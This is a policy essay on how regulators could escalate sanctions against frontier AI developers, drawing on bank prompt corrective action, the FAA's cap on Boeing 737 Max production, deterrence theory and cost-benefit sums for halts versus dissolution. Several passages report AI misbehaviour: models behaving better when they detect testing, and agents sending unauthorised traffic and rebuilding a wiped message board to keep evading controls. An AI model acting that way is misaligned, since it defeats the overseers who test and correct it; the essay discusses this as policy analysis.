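A developer that dislikes a country's rules can stop selling there, which is fairly easy, or move its operations elsewhere. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from the EU because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment.

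Moving a laboratory is much harder. A large data centre takes years to build and a great deal of electricity to run, and many researchers would not want to emigrate. The home government can also interfere. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry soon said it would examine the deal. The United States could use its export controls to obstruct a move.

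Moving within the United States is far easier. A developer could leave California for Texas and keep its customers, investors and data centres. California could still regulate what the company sold to Californians, but it would have a weaker claim to regulate how the company trained its models and used them internally.

A company can also evade a halt without moving its headquarters, for example by renting chips abroad through a subsidiary or sending a checkpoint to a foreign partner that finishes the run. An order should therefore bind the company and everyone it controls, wherever the computers are. Cloud companies could help by verifying their customers' identities, as ControlAI's licence scheme would require.

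Courts should consider the risk of relocation when they judge whether an order is proportionate. In the earlier comparison, a halt removed 95 percent of a risk, and resident inspectors removed 90 percent at a tenth of the cost. If there is a 30 percent chance that the developer would respond to a halt by continuing the same work abroad, the halt removes only about 67 percent of the risk on average. The inspectors would then protect the public better, unless inspections would also drive the developer away.

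## Evidence on graduated sanctions from other industries

A regulator that could send in inspectors or order a halt has to decide which to try first, and no AI regulator has imposed enough sanctions to show what works. Bank and aviation regulators have far more experience. American banking law is the closest model for graduated sanctions on frontier developers, because it sets out in advance what officials must do as a bank's condition worsens.

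### Prompt corrective action for banks

Congress created this system, known as prompt corrective action, in 1991 after a wave of bank failures. Its auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had just examined 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reports that regulators preferred to work informally with such banks. In about half the cases, the bank's capital did not improve or the underlying problem remained. In 37 of the 72, GAO thought regulators should have taken stronger action.

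Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available. The sample was small, but this is still fairly good evidence for firm enforcement, because regulators usually keep those measures for the banks in the worst condition, which should make the measures look less effective than they are.

GAO proposed tripwires, specific signs of trouble that would require officials to act. Congress adopted a version that relies mainly on capital, which is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. Capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures them. Section 1831o (text on govinfo) sorts banks into five categories by capital, and regulators set the exact percentages for each. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) gives the thresholds that applied during the financial crisis.

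| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Possible limits on deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | Recovery plan and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | At least one severe measure, such as dismissal of managers or a forced sale |
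| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | | | Receivership, normally within 90 days |

The first two ratios count risky loans more heavily than safe assets, while the leverage ratio treats all assets alike. A bank that falls short on any one of the three ratios drops into a lower category. In 2015, regulators raised the thresholds for Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, and added a ratio for common shares, but the ladder is otherwise much the same.

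An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets. Until regulators accept the plan, the bank normally may not grow from one quarter to the next, buy other companies, open branches or enter new businesses.

If the bank's capital falls further, or it fails to produce and follow an acceptable plan, regulators must take at least one measure from a longer list. They can make the bank issue shares, merge, shrink or give up a risky activity. They can also order it to dismiss managers or sell a subsidiary that is close to failing, or make the parent company sell the bank. Senior executives cannot receive bonuses without permission.

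Under this law, regulators can require a bank to dismiss any director or senior executive who had held office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalised. They do not have to prove misconduct, as they would to ban someone from banking. The manager has ten days to ask for reinstatement and gets a hearing within 30 days of asking, but must prove that staying would materially strengthen the bank. That burden of proof is harsh, though a dismissed manager can still work elsewhere. An AI statute could copy this power for founders who have run an unsafe company but cannot be proved dishonest.

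Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, regulators have 90 days to appoint a receiver, who sells or winds up the bank, or a conservator, who runs it. The law is unusual in requiring officials to justify waiting. They can choose another course only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees and they document why it would work better, and they must decide again every 90 days. If the bank's capital is still critically low after about nine months, they must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets strict conditions and the heads of its regulator and the FDIC certify that it is viable.

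### How the system performed in the financial crisis

From the start of 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. GAO found that 270 of them had failed by the end of that period and another 223 were still in trouble. Forty-six had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund. Only 30, about 5 percent, were open and out of trouble.

Congress had wanted regulators to close failing banks before the deposit insurance fund lost money, but all 270 failures of banks subject to prompt corrective action caused losses. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without falling into the lowest capital categories, and their median loss was 29.1 percent. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, prompt corrective action seemed to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percent of assets, but that difference could easily have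 been chance. The comparison group of 25 banks may also have been too small to reveal a moderate benefit.

These figures exclude banks that never became undercapitalised. Officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. The system may therefore have prevented failures that would not appear in a study of troubled banks, even if it did little for banks already failing.

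Much of the problem was that capital is a lagging measure. A bank's capital falls only when it records losses, after borrowers have stopped paying. At the start of 2007, overdue loans and similar problem assets made up 1.29 percent of assets at banks that later failed, against 0.64 percent at healthy ones. A year later, before most of the failures, the figures were 4.54 and 1.25 percent. By the time capital fell below the threshold, it was often too late, and nearly half of the 270 banks failed after two quarters or less in the undercapitalised categories. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, also attributed the system's poor results to its reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn.

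Regulators usually had warning that a bank was in trouble, but they had no duty to act early and used their power to do so inconsistently. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. The law also let regulators treat a bank as if it were in a lower capital category if they found unsafe practices and gave it a chance to be heard. Yet in many cases they took no enforcement action, or acted only days before the bank failed or hit a capital threshold.

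GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. Earlier triggers would cause more false alarms, and GAO warned that unnecessary intervention in healthy banks could be expensive. Still, its statistical model suggests earlier warnings would have been useful. Using data from early 2008, the model estimated a 20 percent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without triggering the capital rules, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

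### The cap on Boeing's production

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737-9 over Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft of the same type the next day.

The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) estimated that the required inspections would take four to eight hours per aircraft. But Boeing had to revise its instructions to airlines, and the agency wanted to study the first 40 inspections before it approved a final procedure on 24 January. The aircraft therefore spent nearly three weeks on the ground. An AI regulator that halts a model until it passes a test should expect a similar delay if nobody has written the test in advance.

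When it approved the inspections, the FAA (2024) also refused to let Boeing expand 737 Max production or open new production lines until it had resolved its quality problems. This capped production at 38 aircraft a month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls the cap unprecedented. A six-week audit then found faults in how Boeing controlled its manufacturing and handled parts. The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for fixing them, and senior FAA officials then met the company every week to review quality measures.

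The conditions for lifting the cap were vague at first. In May 2024 the agency's head, Mike Whitaker, said it would stay "until we're satisfied", but gave no specific targets or date (AviationPros, *FAA Keeps Cap on Boeing 737 Max Production as Safety Concerns Persist*). By September he wanted Boeing's quality measures to be "in the green" (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing Must Be 'in the Green' Before 737 Max Cap Is Lifted*, 2024). Boeing could tolerate this uncertainty because it had no immediate plans to increase production. A frontier developer waiting to start its next training run would have a stronger claim to know exactly what it had to do.

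The agency has relaxed its controls in steps. It raised the limit to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, after inspectors reviewed the production lines. In May 2026 it approved 47, according to AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says*, and Boeing's chief executive expects further increases of five, about six months apart. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Boeing must also pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from a new fourth line.

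The FAA was just as cautious in returning another power to Boeing. In 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people, it took full control of the final safety approval of each new 737 Max. In September 2025 it let Boeing approve some aircraft again, but only in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025).

The FAA's cap on 737 Max production gave Boeing a much larger incentive than the fines did. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) reports that the FAA sought $3.1 million for a series of alleged violations that included the door plug incident. If each aircraft brings in about $50 million, building four more a month would add $2.4 billion a year in sales. Boeing would not lose all of those sales under the cap, because it has orders for more than 6,200 aircraft and most customers will wait. An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival much faster, so a similar limit would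 probably hurt the developer more.

It is hard to tell how much the cap improved quality. According to Yamat and Funk, investigations and a strike kept production well below the limit in 2024, and Boeing reached 38 a month only in the second quarter of 2025. Boeing also changed its chief executive in 2024, and airlines were demanding improvements. The grounding of the 737 Max for nearly two years after the crashes was a far more severe sanction, yet it had not prevented the later lapses in manufacturing. The case is better evidence that a regulator can limit a company's output for years without closing it, and can loosen the limit as the company improves.

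### Studies of many companies

A single case cannot show whether escalation works in general. The most thorough attempt to combine the evidence is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews of social policy. It describes corporate crime as "a poorly understood problem with little known about effective strategies" to prevent it.

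*What Works?*, a later meta-analysis by members of the same team (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), pooled 80 estimates from 58 studies of how offending by companies is affected by laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending, and the result varied with the type of study. Combinations deterred offending more consistently, and the team concluded that the findings support responsive regulation, the theory behind the enforcement pyramid.

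That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. A combination of inspections, warnings and fines may work because companies face several pressures at once, rather than because the regulator applies them in order of severity. The review also used a very broad definition of corporate crime, so it combined quite different offences. John Braithwaite helped devise the pyramid and had good reason to welcome the result, but his *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) notes that most of the tests had limits, while praising the team's diligence.

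Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested the theory more directly in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), using a survey about Australia's competition and consumer regulator answered by 999 large Australian businesses. Firms that had dealt with the regulator's investigators described how officials had treated them, how they now felt about the regulator and what they did to comply.

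Nielsen and Parker looked for two styles of enforcement. In "tit for tat", officials cooperate with firms that cooperate and get tougher with those that do not. In "restorative justice", they treat the firm with respect and try to repair the harm. Nielsen and Parker found little sign that officials used tit for tat, and only limited evidence that it improved firms' behaviour when they did. Restorative treatment was linked to better attitudes but not to better behaviour.

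This is weak support for the pyramid, but not strong evidence against it. Firms reported on their own compliance, and some surely overstated it. The survey also could not separate cause from effect, since regulators are more likely to be tough on firms that behave badly. If officials rarely escalated, the study could not provide much evidence about the effects of escalation.

### Penalties too severe to use or too large to pay

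Escalation depends on managers believing that the regulator will take the next step. In the earlier example, withdrawing a developer's models from the EU for two months cost it $1.7 billion in sales. If managers see a 50% chance of that happening, the expected loss is $850 million. Dissolving a developer worth $380 billion would be far worse for its owners, but if managers put the chance at one in 2,000, the expected loss is only $190 million, less than a quarter as much.

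Milder sanctions can make severe ones more believable, because managers who thought dissolution almost impossible may start to worry about it once a fine and a withdrawal have failed.

Banking regulators told GAO that prompt corrective action helped state officials close failing banks when others were pressing them to wait. Some officials and an industry group also said that large banks were more likely to get financial help or extra time, so the closure rule probably worked best against small banks. Nearly all frontier developers would resemble the large banks.

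Boeing has had similar protection. The Justice Department prosecuted it over the two 737 Max crashes, then agreed in 2025 to drop the case in return for more than $1.1 billion in payments and investments. A conviction could have threatened its government contracts. The production cap was much easier to keep in place because it did not cut off any of Boeing's customers.

In *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick* (1981), the law professor John Coffee described a separate limit, the "deterrence trap". By the deterrence formula, a fine works only if it is larger than the gain from a breach, *G*, divided by the chance of being fined, *p*. But a company cannot pay more than its total wealth, *W*. No fine can deter the breach if

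*G* / *p* > *W*.

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could gain $3 billion by skipping its safety work. If the chance of being fined were 10 percent, the fine would have to exceed $30 billion to deter it, which is more than the company is worth. The regulator would need to raise the chance above 15 percent before a fine within the company's means could deter it. If managers think winning the race to a much more capable model is worth $15 billion, the chance would have to be above 75 percent.

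Coffee suggested that companies pay some penalties in new shares instead of cash, which he called an equity fine. A developer worth $20 billion with $2 billion in the bank could not pay a $5 billion fine without a crisis. It could instead give a victims' fund one new share for every three existing shares. The fund would then own a quarter of the company, and the developer would keep its cash for salaries and security. Equity fines make larger penalties practical, but they still cannot take more than the company is worth.

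Growth limits avoid that problem because they reduce the gain from breaking the rules. A nearly insolvent bank may gamble on risky loans, but it has less money to gamble with if it cannot grow. A nearly insolvent developer might similarly gamble on a dangerous release, and a cap on its next training run would restrain it in the same way.

### What an AI regulator could copy

A growth limit would be the easiest of these measures to transfer to AI. A regulator could forbid a developer to start any training run larger than its last one until the developer had passed a security audit. Customers would keep the models they already use, as they would if the regulator refused a training licence. The developer could still make some progress through better algorithms, so the limit would slow a dangerous project but might not stop it.

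The trigger is harder to copy because AI has no agreed measure like bank capital, which accountants can calculate for every bank each quarter under common rules. Developers can count incidents or failed tests, but they test in different ways, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. If reported incidents triggered sanctions automatically, developers would also have a reason to report fewer.

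GAO's findings suggest using several early signs that outsiders can check. A developer could face a growth limit if it missed an audit deadline, if testers managed to break into the servers that hold its weights, or if it failed to shut down a model in a drill. These failures can happen well before any harm. They would not reveal a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for, so officials would still need some discretion.

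Discretion alone did not work well in banking, so an AI statute should also require officials to justify waiting, as banking law does. Banking's ninety-day deadline would be too long for a model that keeps evading its controls, so officials could instead have ten days to act or publish their reasons for not acting. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must also report on how well the regulator supervised the bank. A similar review after a serious AI incident could show whether officials had ignored warnings.

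GAO studied 569 banks, but there are too few frontier AI developers to learn from in the same way. If a regulator tried a growth limit on one developer and a fine on another, it could not tell much from the results because the companies would differ in so many other ways. A developer's failure would also be harder to manage than a bank's. When a bank closes on a Friday, its insured depositors can often use another bank's branches by Monday. An AI developer may have no safe buyer, and its customers have no insurance.

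The bank ladder also depends on early mistakes being repairable. The insurance fund lost billions of dollars in the crisis, but banks later paid enough in premiums to rebuild it. Nobody can recall stolen model weights or undo deaths from a virus that a model helped to design. For dangers like these, a regulator should not have to start with a warning letter. The FAA grounded the 737-9 within a day and only then moved in stages towards normal supervision, using inspections and a production cap.

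But the FAA could justify its order with physical evidence, a hole in the side of an aircraft. An AI regulator trying to prevent a first disaster would often have only test results or an employee's warning, so it would sometimes halt a model that was safe.

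## Arguments over how severe the powers should be

The number of safe models a regulator should be willing to halt to prevent a disaster depends on how likely the disaster is, how bad it would be and how much harm each halt would do. The debate over enforcement powers is mainly about how likely a disaster is, although some people also distrust the officials who would order the halts.

### The case for severe powers

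Supporters of the harshest sanctions think that humanity may not survive its first big mistake with AI. *A Narrow Path* describes the present course as "unmanaged and uncontrolled" and says it leads to AI that threatens human extinction. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), argues that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Sanders, as quoted by Stan, compares the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff and says that "you hit the brakes" rather than just ease off the accelerator.

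How severe the powers should be depends on whether anyone can tell which level of AI capability would be dangerous. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, starts from the premise that nobody knows which level would be fatal. On that premise, the danger could begin with any new model, so no model is safe to train, and preventing superintelligence amounts to "stopping AI research and development entirely". The website presents its ideas for doing this as first drafts.

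Supporters of severe powers also think companies will not stop voluntarily. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders's office argues that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises, and that the bill would hold them to their word.

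The complaint is fair because a company's promise to stop is weak if only the company can enforce it. But the complaint supports a legal duty to halt, backed by court orders, more than it supports dissolving the company. To justify dissolution, supporters must also argue that managers who expect to own the most valuable technology in history will risk any penalty that leaves their company in business.

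These views have some support in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

### Powers held in reserve

California's plan would let the state cap AI that designs its own successors, but would not impose a cap itself. The outside experts who advised on it were Jason Goldman, a former White House official, and professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. California's governor argues that without strict checks and "authority to act when required", dangerous incidents could become more frequent and people could lose control of the technology.

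The case for granting such powers early is that a legislature needs months to write a good law and may have only hours in an emergency. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a comparison with stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move by an amount chosen in advance, "when everyone was calm". An unused power also places little burden on developers beyond the work of preparing for it.

A reserve power is weak because someone has to decide to use it. In *We must pressure AI companies*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Mark Brakel (2026) wants companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties.

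Khanna and the Californian experts might well agree on the eventual safeguards, but Khanna's plan would stop the research until officials act, while California's would let it continue in the meantime. Since governments are usually slow, this difference could matter more than the wording of the safeguards.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until researchers have better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it behave as intended. But he opposes Sanders and Casar's bill because its ban would be permanent and the United States would impose it alone.

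### Disclosure and verification first

Ziosi and her co-authors would start by gathering more evidence. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies" and acting too late could leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53's disclosure duties should ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach.

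Legislators would probably write a better shutdown law if they had two years of incident reports to draw on. Rules written in 2023 to address the dangers of chatbots, for example, would have barely covered agents that break into other companies' servers.

Ziosi and her co-authors do not think disclosure is enough. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want California to prepare for recursive self-improvement. Their position is compatible with reserve powers if officials wait for evidence before using them. It is much harder to reconcile with an immediate pause, because developers who stop building stronger models will produce little new evidence about what such models do.

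Under this approach, the evidence may come in the form of a catastrophe. The approach also depends on someone acting on the reports. If a developer discloses that its agents keep escaping and the state has no power to intervene, the public will know more about the danger but will be no safer.

### The case against severe powers

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is one of the best-known opponents of precautionary rules for new technology. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that basing a country's policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best-case ones from ever happening. Officials tend to overlook the patients a new tool would have cured, because the harm from never building it isn't visible. In a 2023 paper for R Street, he called pauses on AI development largely futile because many countries would not give up AI while their adversaries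 were improving it.

The Trump administration makes a similar argument about competition. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Fortune reports that President Trump has since resisted calls for more oversight, even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

The administration has been less permissive in practice. Its June directive restricting two Anthropic models gave no details of the security concern, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic believed the reason was a single potential jailbreak (a way of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), which the head of Amazon had reported to the government. Anthropic complied but objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify a recall.

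Customers abroad lost the models too, and an American official weighing the harm from a halt could easily overlook them. A paper publicised by the University of Surrey advises governments to add the loss of frontier AI to their national risk registers, alongside dangers such as floods and pandemics.

Civil liberties opponents worry less about growth than about who would use the powers. Armstrong, in *The US just blacklisted an AI company. Is yours next?*, writes that the Pentagon punished Anthropic "for what it refused to allow". Orders against publishing research or model weights would also raise free speech problems. American judges are very reluctant to allow prior restraints, which ban publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed one only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A halt to training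 restricts conduct more than speech, so a government could defend it more easily.

Much of this criticism supports better limits on the powers, such as expiry dates and quick access to a court. But opponents can reply that officials do not always respect limits, citing how Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### What developers have asked for

Industry leaders have made it harder to argue that AI developers don't need to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. Later that month, technology executives urged the United Nations to act, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban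 AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

They ask governments to get involved because no company can slow its rivals. A developer that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that investors have paid for speed, citing an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A company with bills that large cannot easily stop on its own initiative.

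A sceptic could answer that leading companies gain from rules that freeze the market while they are ahead. That may be part of their motive, but they could still be right about the danger. Their commitments are also modest. Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators permanent access to their companies, which is useful but does not let the evaluators stop anything.

### When a halt is worth its cost

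A simple calculation shows where these positions part. Let *p* be the chance that a developer's work causes a disaster if nobody intervenes, and *r* the share of that risk that an order removes. If the disaster would do harm *H* and the order costs *C*, the order is worth making when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose officials estimate a 1 percent chance that a model in training will break into outside computer systems and cause $100 billion of damage. A 30-day halt would cost $300 million and halve the risk, because testers would have an even chance of finding a dangerous fault, and officials would keep the model off until the developer fixed any fault they found. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $500 million, so the halt is worth ordering.

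Dissolving the developer might remove 80 percent of the risk, since a hidden copy of the model could survive. If the company is worth $100 billion and its chips and contracts would sell for $40 billion, dissolution destroys $60 billion in value for an expected benefit of $800 million.

| Chance of disaster | Expected benefit of a 30-day halt (cost: $300 million) | Expected benefit of dissolution (cost: $60 billion) |
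|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $80 million |
| 1% | $500 million | $800 million |
| 10% | $5 billion | $8 billion |

A tenfold change in the estimated risk reverses the decision about the halt but does not change the decision about dissolution. The halt is worth its cost once the chance of disaster passes 0.6 percent. Dissolution would need a chance above 75 percent, and officials who were that confident of disaster would surely delete the model first.

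These results depend on the size of the harm. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, about a twelfth of what the world produces in a year, the threshold for dissolution falls from 75 percent to 0.75 percent.

### Disputed estimates and enormous harms

Nobody has a reliable way to measure *p*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. He knows the technology well, but his figure is a judgement, because there are no past cases to calculate it from.

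Hubinger's figure is also an estimate for the whole industry over ten years. Spread evenly over the decade and among five developers, a 10 percent risk is about one in 5,700 per developer per month. The real risk would not be spread evenly, because later models will be more capable and some developers are more careful than others. The figure is therefore of little help to an official deciding whether to halt one training run this month.

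Extinction also makes *H* so large that even a tiny chance of it can justify severe powers. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, far less than American agencies use when they assess safety rules, the harm is $8 quadrillion. A 30-day halt would then be worth its cost if the chance of extinction were above one in 13 million, and dissolution if it were above about one in 107,000. On these numbers a regulator could justify almost any measure, because nobody can show that the risk from a new model is below these thresholds.

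Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an immense reward that almost certainly does not exist. A common response is that officials who count a one-in-a-million chance that a model causes extinction should also count a one-in-a-million chance that halting it does. A halt might delay the tool that would have stopped a deadly pandemic, or give a reckless developer the lead.

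This is a good answer to someone who admits the risk is tiny. It has no force against Hubinger, who thinks the risk is large, or against the Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Fortune, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Anyone who shares that view and thinks closing companies would help has a coherent case for very severe powers.

A regulator still needs a rule that works when its own experts' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of thousands. The most practical rule is to require evidence about the particular model, such as a failed test or an actual escape, before issuing an order, and to use the general risk estimates to set how much the state spends looking for such evidence. This rule also fits the last step of the legal test, where a court counts only the benefit of the order it is reviewing.

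### Work that moves to a rival

When a developer stops, some of the risk may move elsewhere as customers change supplier and engineers change jobs. The calculation so far does not account for this.

Suppose that 60 percent of a dissolved developer's work moves to rivals, and that the rivals are 1.5 times as likely to cause a disaster with it. Dissolution removes 80 percent of the original risk, but the rivals add back 90 percent (0.6 × 1.5). A disaster would then be slightly more likely than before, and the state would have destroyed $60 billion.

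A 30-day halt has much less of this effect because few people change jobs or software in a month. If 5 percent of the work moves, the rivals add back 7.5 percent of the risk, and the halt removes 42.5 percent. At a 1 percent chance of disaster, the halt's expected benefit falls from $500 million to $425 million, which is still more than the halt costs.

Any developer can use this argument to excuse itself by claiming that its rivals are worse, and that claim is often hard to check. Its truth matters a great deal, because if the rivals in the example were only as dangerous as the dissolved company, dissolution would still remove 20 percent of the risk.

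A rule that covers every developer in the country mostly solves the problem at home, though it could make things worse abroad. That domestic benefit is one good reason for the general pause that Sanders and Casar want. Critics of Sanders's stock tax warn that it would drive AI companies overseas, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), and they could say the same of a pause. Sanders's office answers that the bill would require the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence.

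Amodei thinks that the more ambitious global agreements are unlikely. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites. Those inspectors were counting missiles, which are easier to find than a training run in an ordinary data centre.

### Time to gather evidence

A halt also gives testers time to learn whether the alarm was justified. In the example, officials thought the model had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The test catches half of dangerous models. Suppose it also wrongly fails 5 percent of safe ones.

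If the model fails, the chance of disaster rises to about 9 percent. Another 30-day halt, with equally good tests, would then have an expected benefit of $4.6 billion, 15 times its cost. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent, below the 0.6 percent threshold, so officials should let training resume. Even after a failed test, dissolution would cost $60 billion and have an expected benefit of only $7.3 billion.

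The main reason to prefer short, renewable orders when the evidence is weak is that officials can reverse them. If officials halt a safe model by mistake, they waste $300 million but can correct the error a month later. Dissolving its developer by mistake would waste $60 billion, and they could not restore the company even if later tests showed the model was safe. The June order against Anthropic would have been easier to defend if it had lasted 30 days and named the test that would end it.

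The time gained by a halt is valuable only if the tests run during it are informative. If dangerous and safe models failed a test equally often, officials would learn nothing from the halt. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June 2026 that there were still no agreed methods for some of the most important evaluations, including measures of self-improvement and loss of control. Governments that want to use halts should therefore fund better tests now, so that officials learn more from each halt.

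### When a short halt comes too late

Supporters of stronger measures can reply that a halt ordered after the first alarm may miss the danger. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026, but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. When the company wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of evaluations restarting. A UN scientific panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems.

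Delay reduces *r*. If there is an even chance that a model will do its damage or copy itself elsewhere before the order takes effect, the halt in the example removes only 25 percent of the risk. Its expected benefit is then $250 million, which is less than its $300 million cost.

A harsher penalty would not help, because dissolving the company in July would also have been too late. Acting earlier and on weaker evidence would help. The regulator would make more mistakes that way, but this is easier to justify when orders are short, because the mistakes are easier to undo.

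Some steps are too dangerous to be left to orders issued afterwards. Publishing a model's weights is one such step, and letting a model design its successors without supervision may be another. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if someone can stop it beforehand. The law should require developers to get permission before taking such steps. A careful developer would have to wait for permission but would stay in business.

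This does not fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares. If any training run could cross the fatal threshold, a regulator that lets training resume after each clean test will eventually allow one that does. The disagreement is about whether tests can ever show that the next model is safe enough, and someone who thinks they cannot has no reason to want the halt to end.

### Whether dissolution can ever be necessary

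An irreversible sanction can be the least restrictive one that works, but the size of the danger is rarely the reason. In the earlier example of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, with its chance still at 1 percent, a 30-day halt has an expected benefit of $50 billion and dissolution has one of $80 billion. Both are worth more than they cost, but dissolution would prevent only $30 billion more in expected harm than the halt, and would cost almost $60 billion more.

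Now suppose that the developer has secretly restarted two halted runs, and officials see only a 10 percent chance that it will obey a third order. The expected benefit of another halt drops to $5 billion. Dissolution would prevent $75 billion more in expected harm, which exceeds its extra cost. The model is no more dangerous than before, but another halt would do less good because the company is likely to ignore it.

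Even then, a court could first put an independent manager in charge. If that cost $5 billion and removed 60 percent of the risk, the expected benefit would be $60 billion, and dissolution would again add far more cost than benefit. So for a large developer with customers and other businesses, dissolution should require repeated, deliberate defiance of orders that a court has upheld, and evidence that new management could not take control.

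Closure is easier to justify for a company that exists only to build a forbidden system. If its owners are also its engineers and it has no other products, an independent manager would have nothing worth saving, and closing it would do the public very little harm. Courts should still order the destruction of its models separately, because the owners could otherwise take the weights with them.

Destroying a dangerous model will be necessary more often than dissolving a company, at least where retraining has failed and no one can safely store a sealed copy. Destroying a stolen copy is even easier to justify, because the thief has no right to keep it and the developer still has the original.

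Prison is irreversible too, because nobody can give back the years served. It may still be the only effective measure against someone who smuggles a model's weights out of a laboratory that was ordered to stop training and finishes the run elsewhere. A fine or an industry ban would do little to deter a person who has already ignored that order and expects the finished model to be worth billions.
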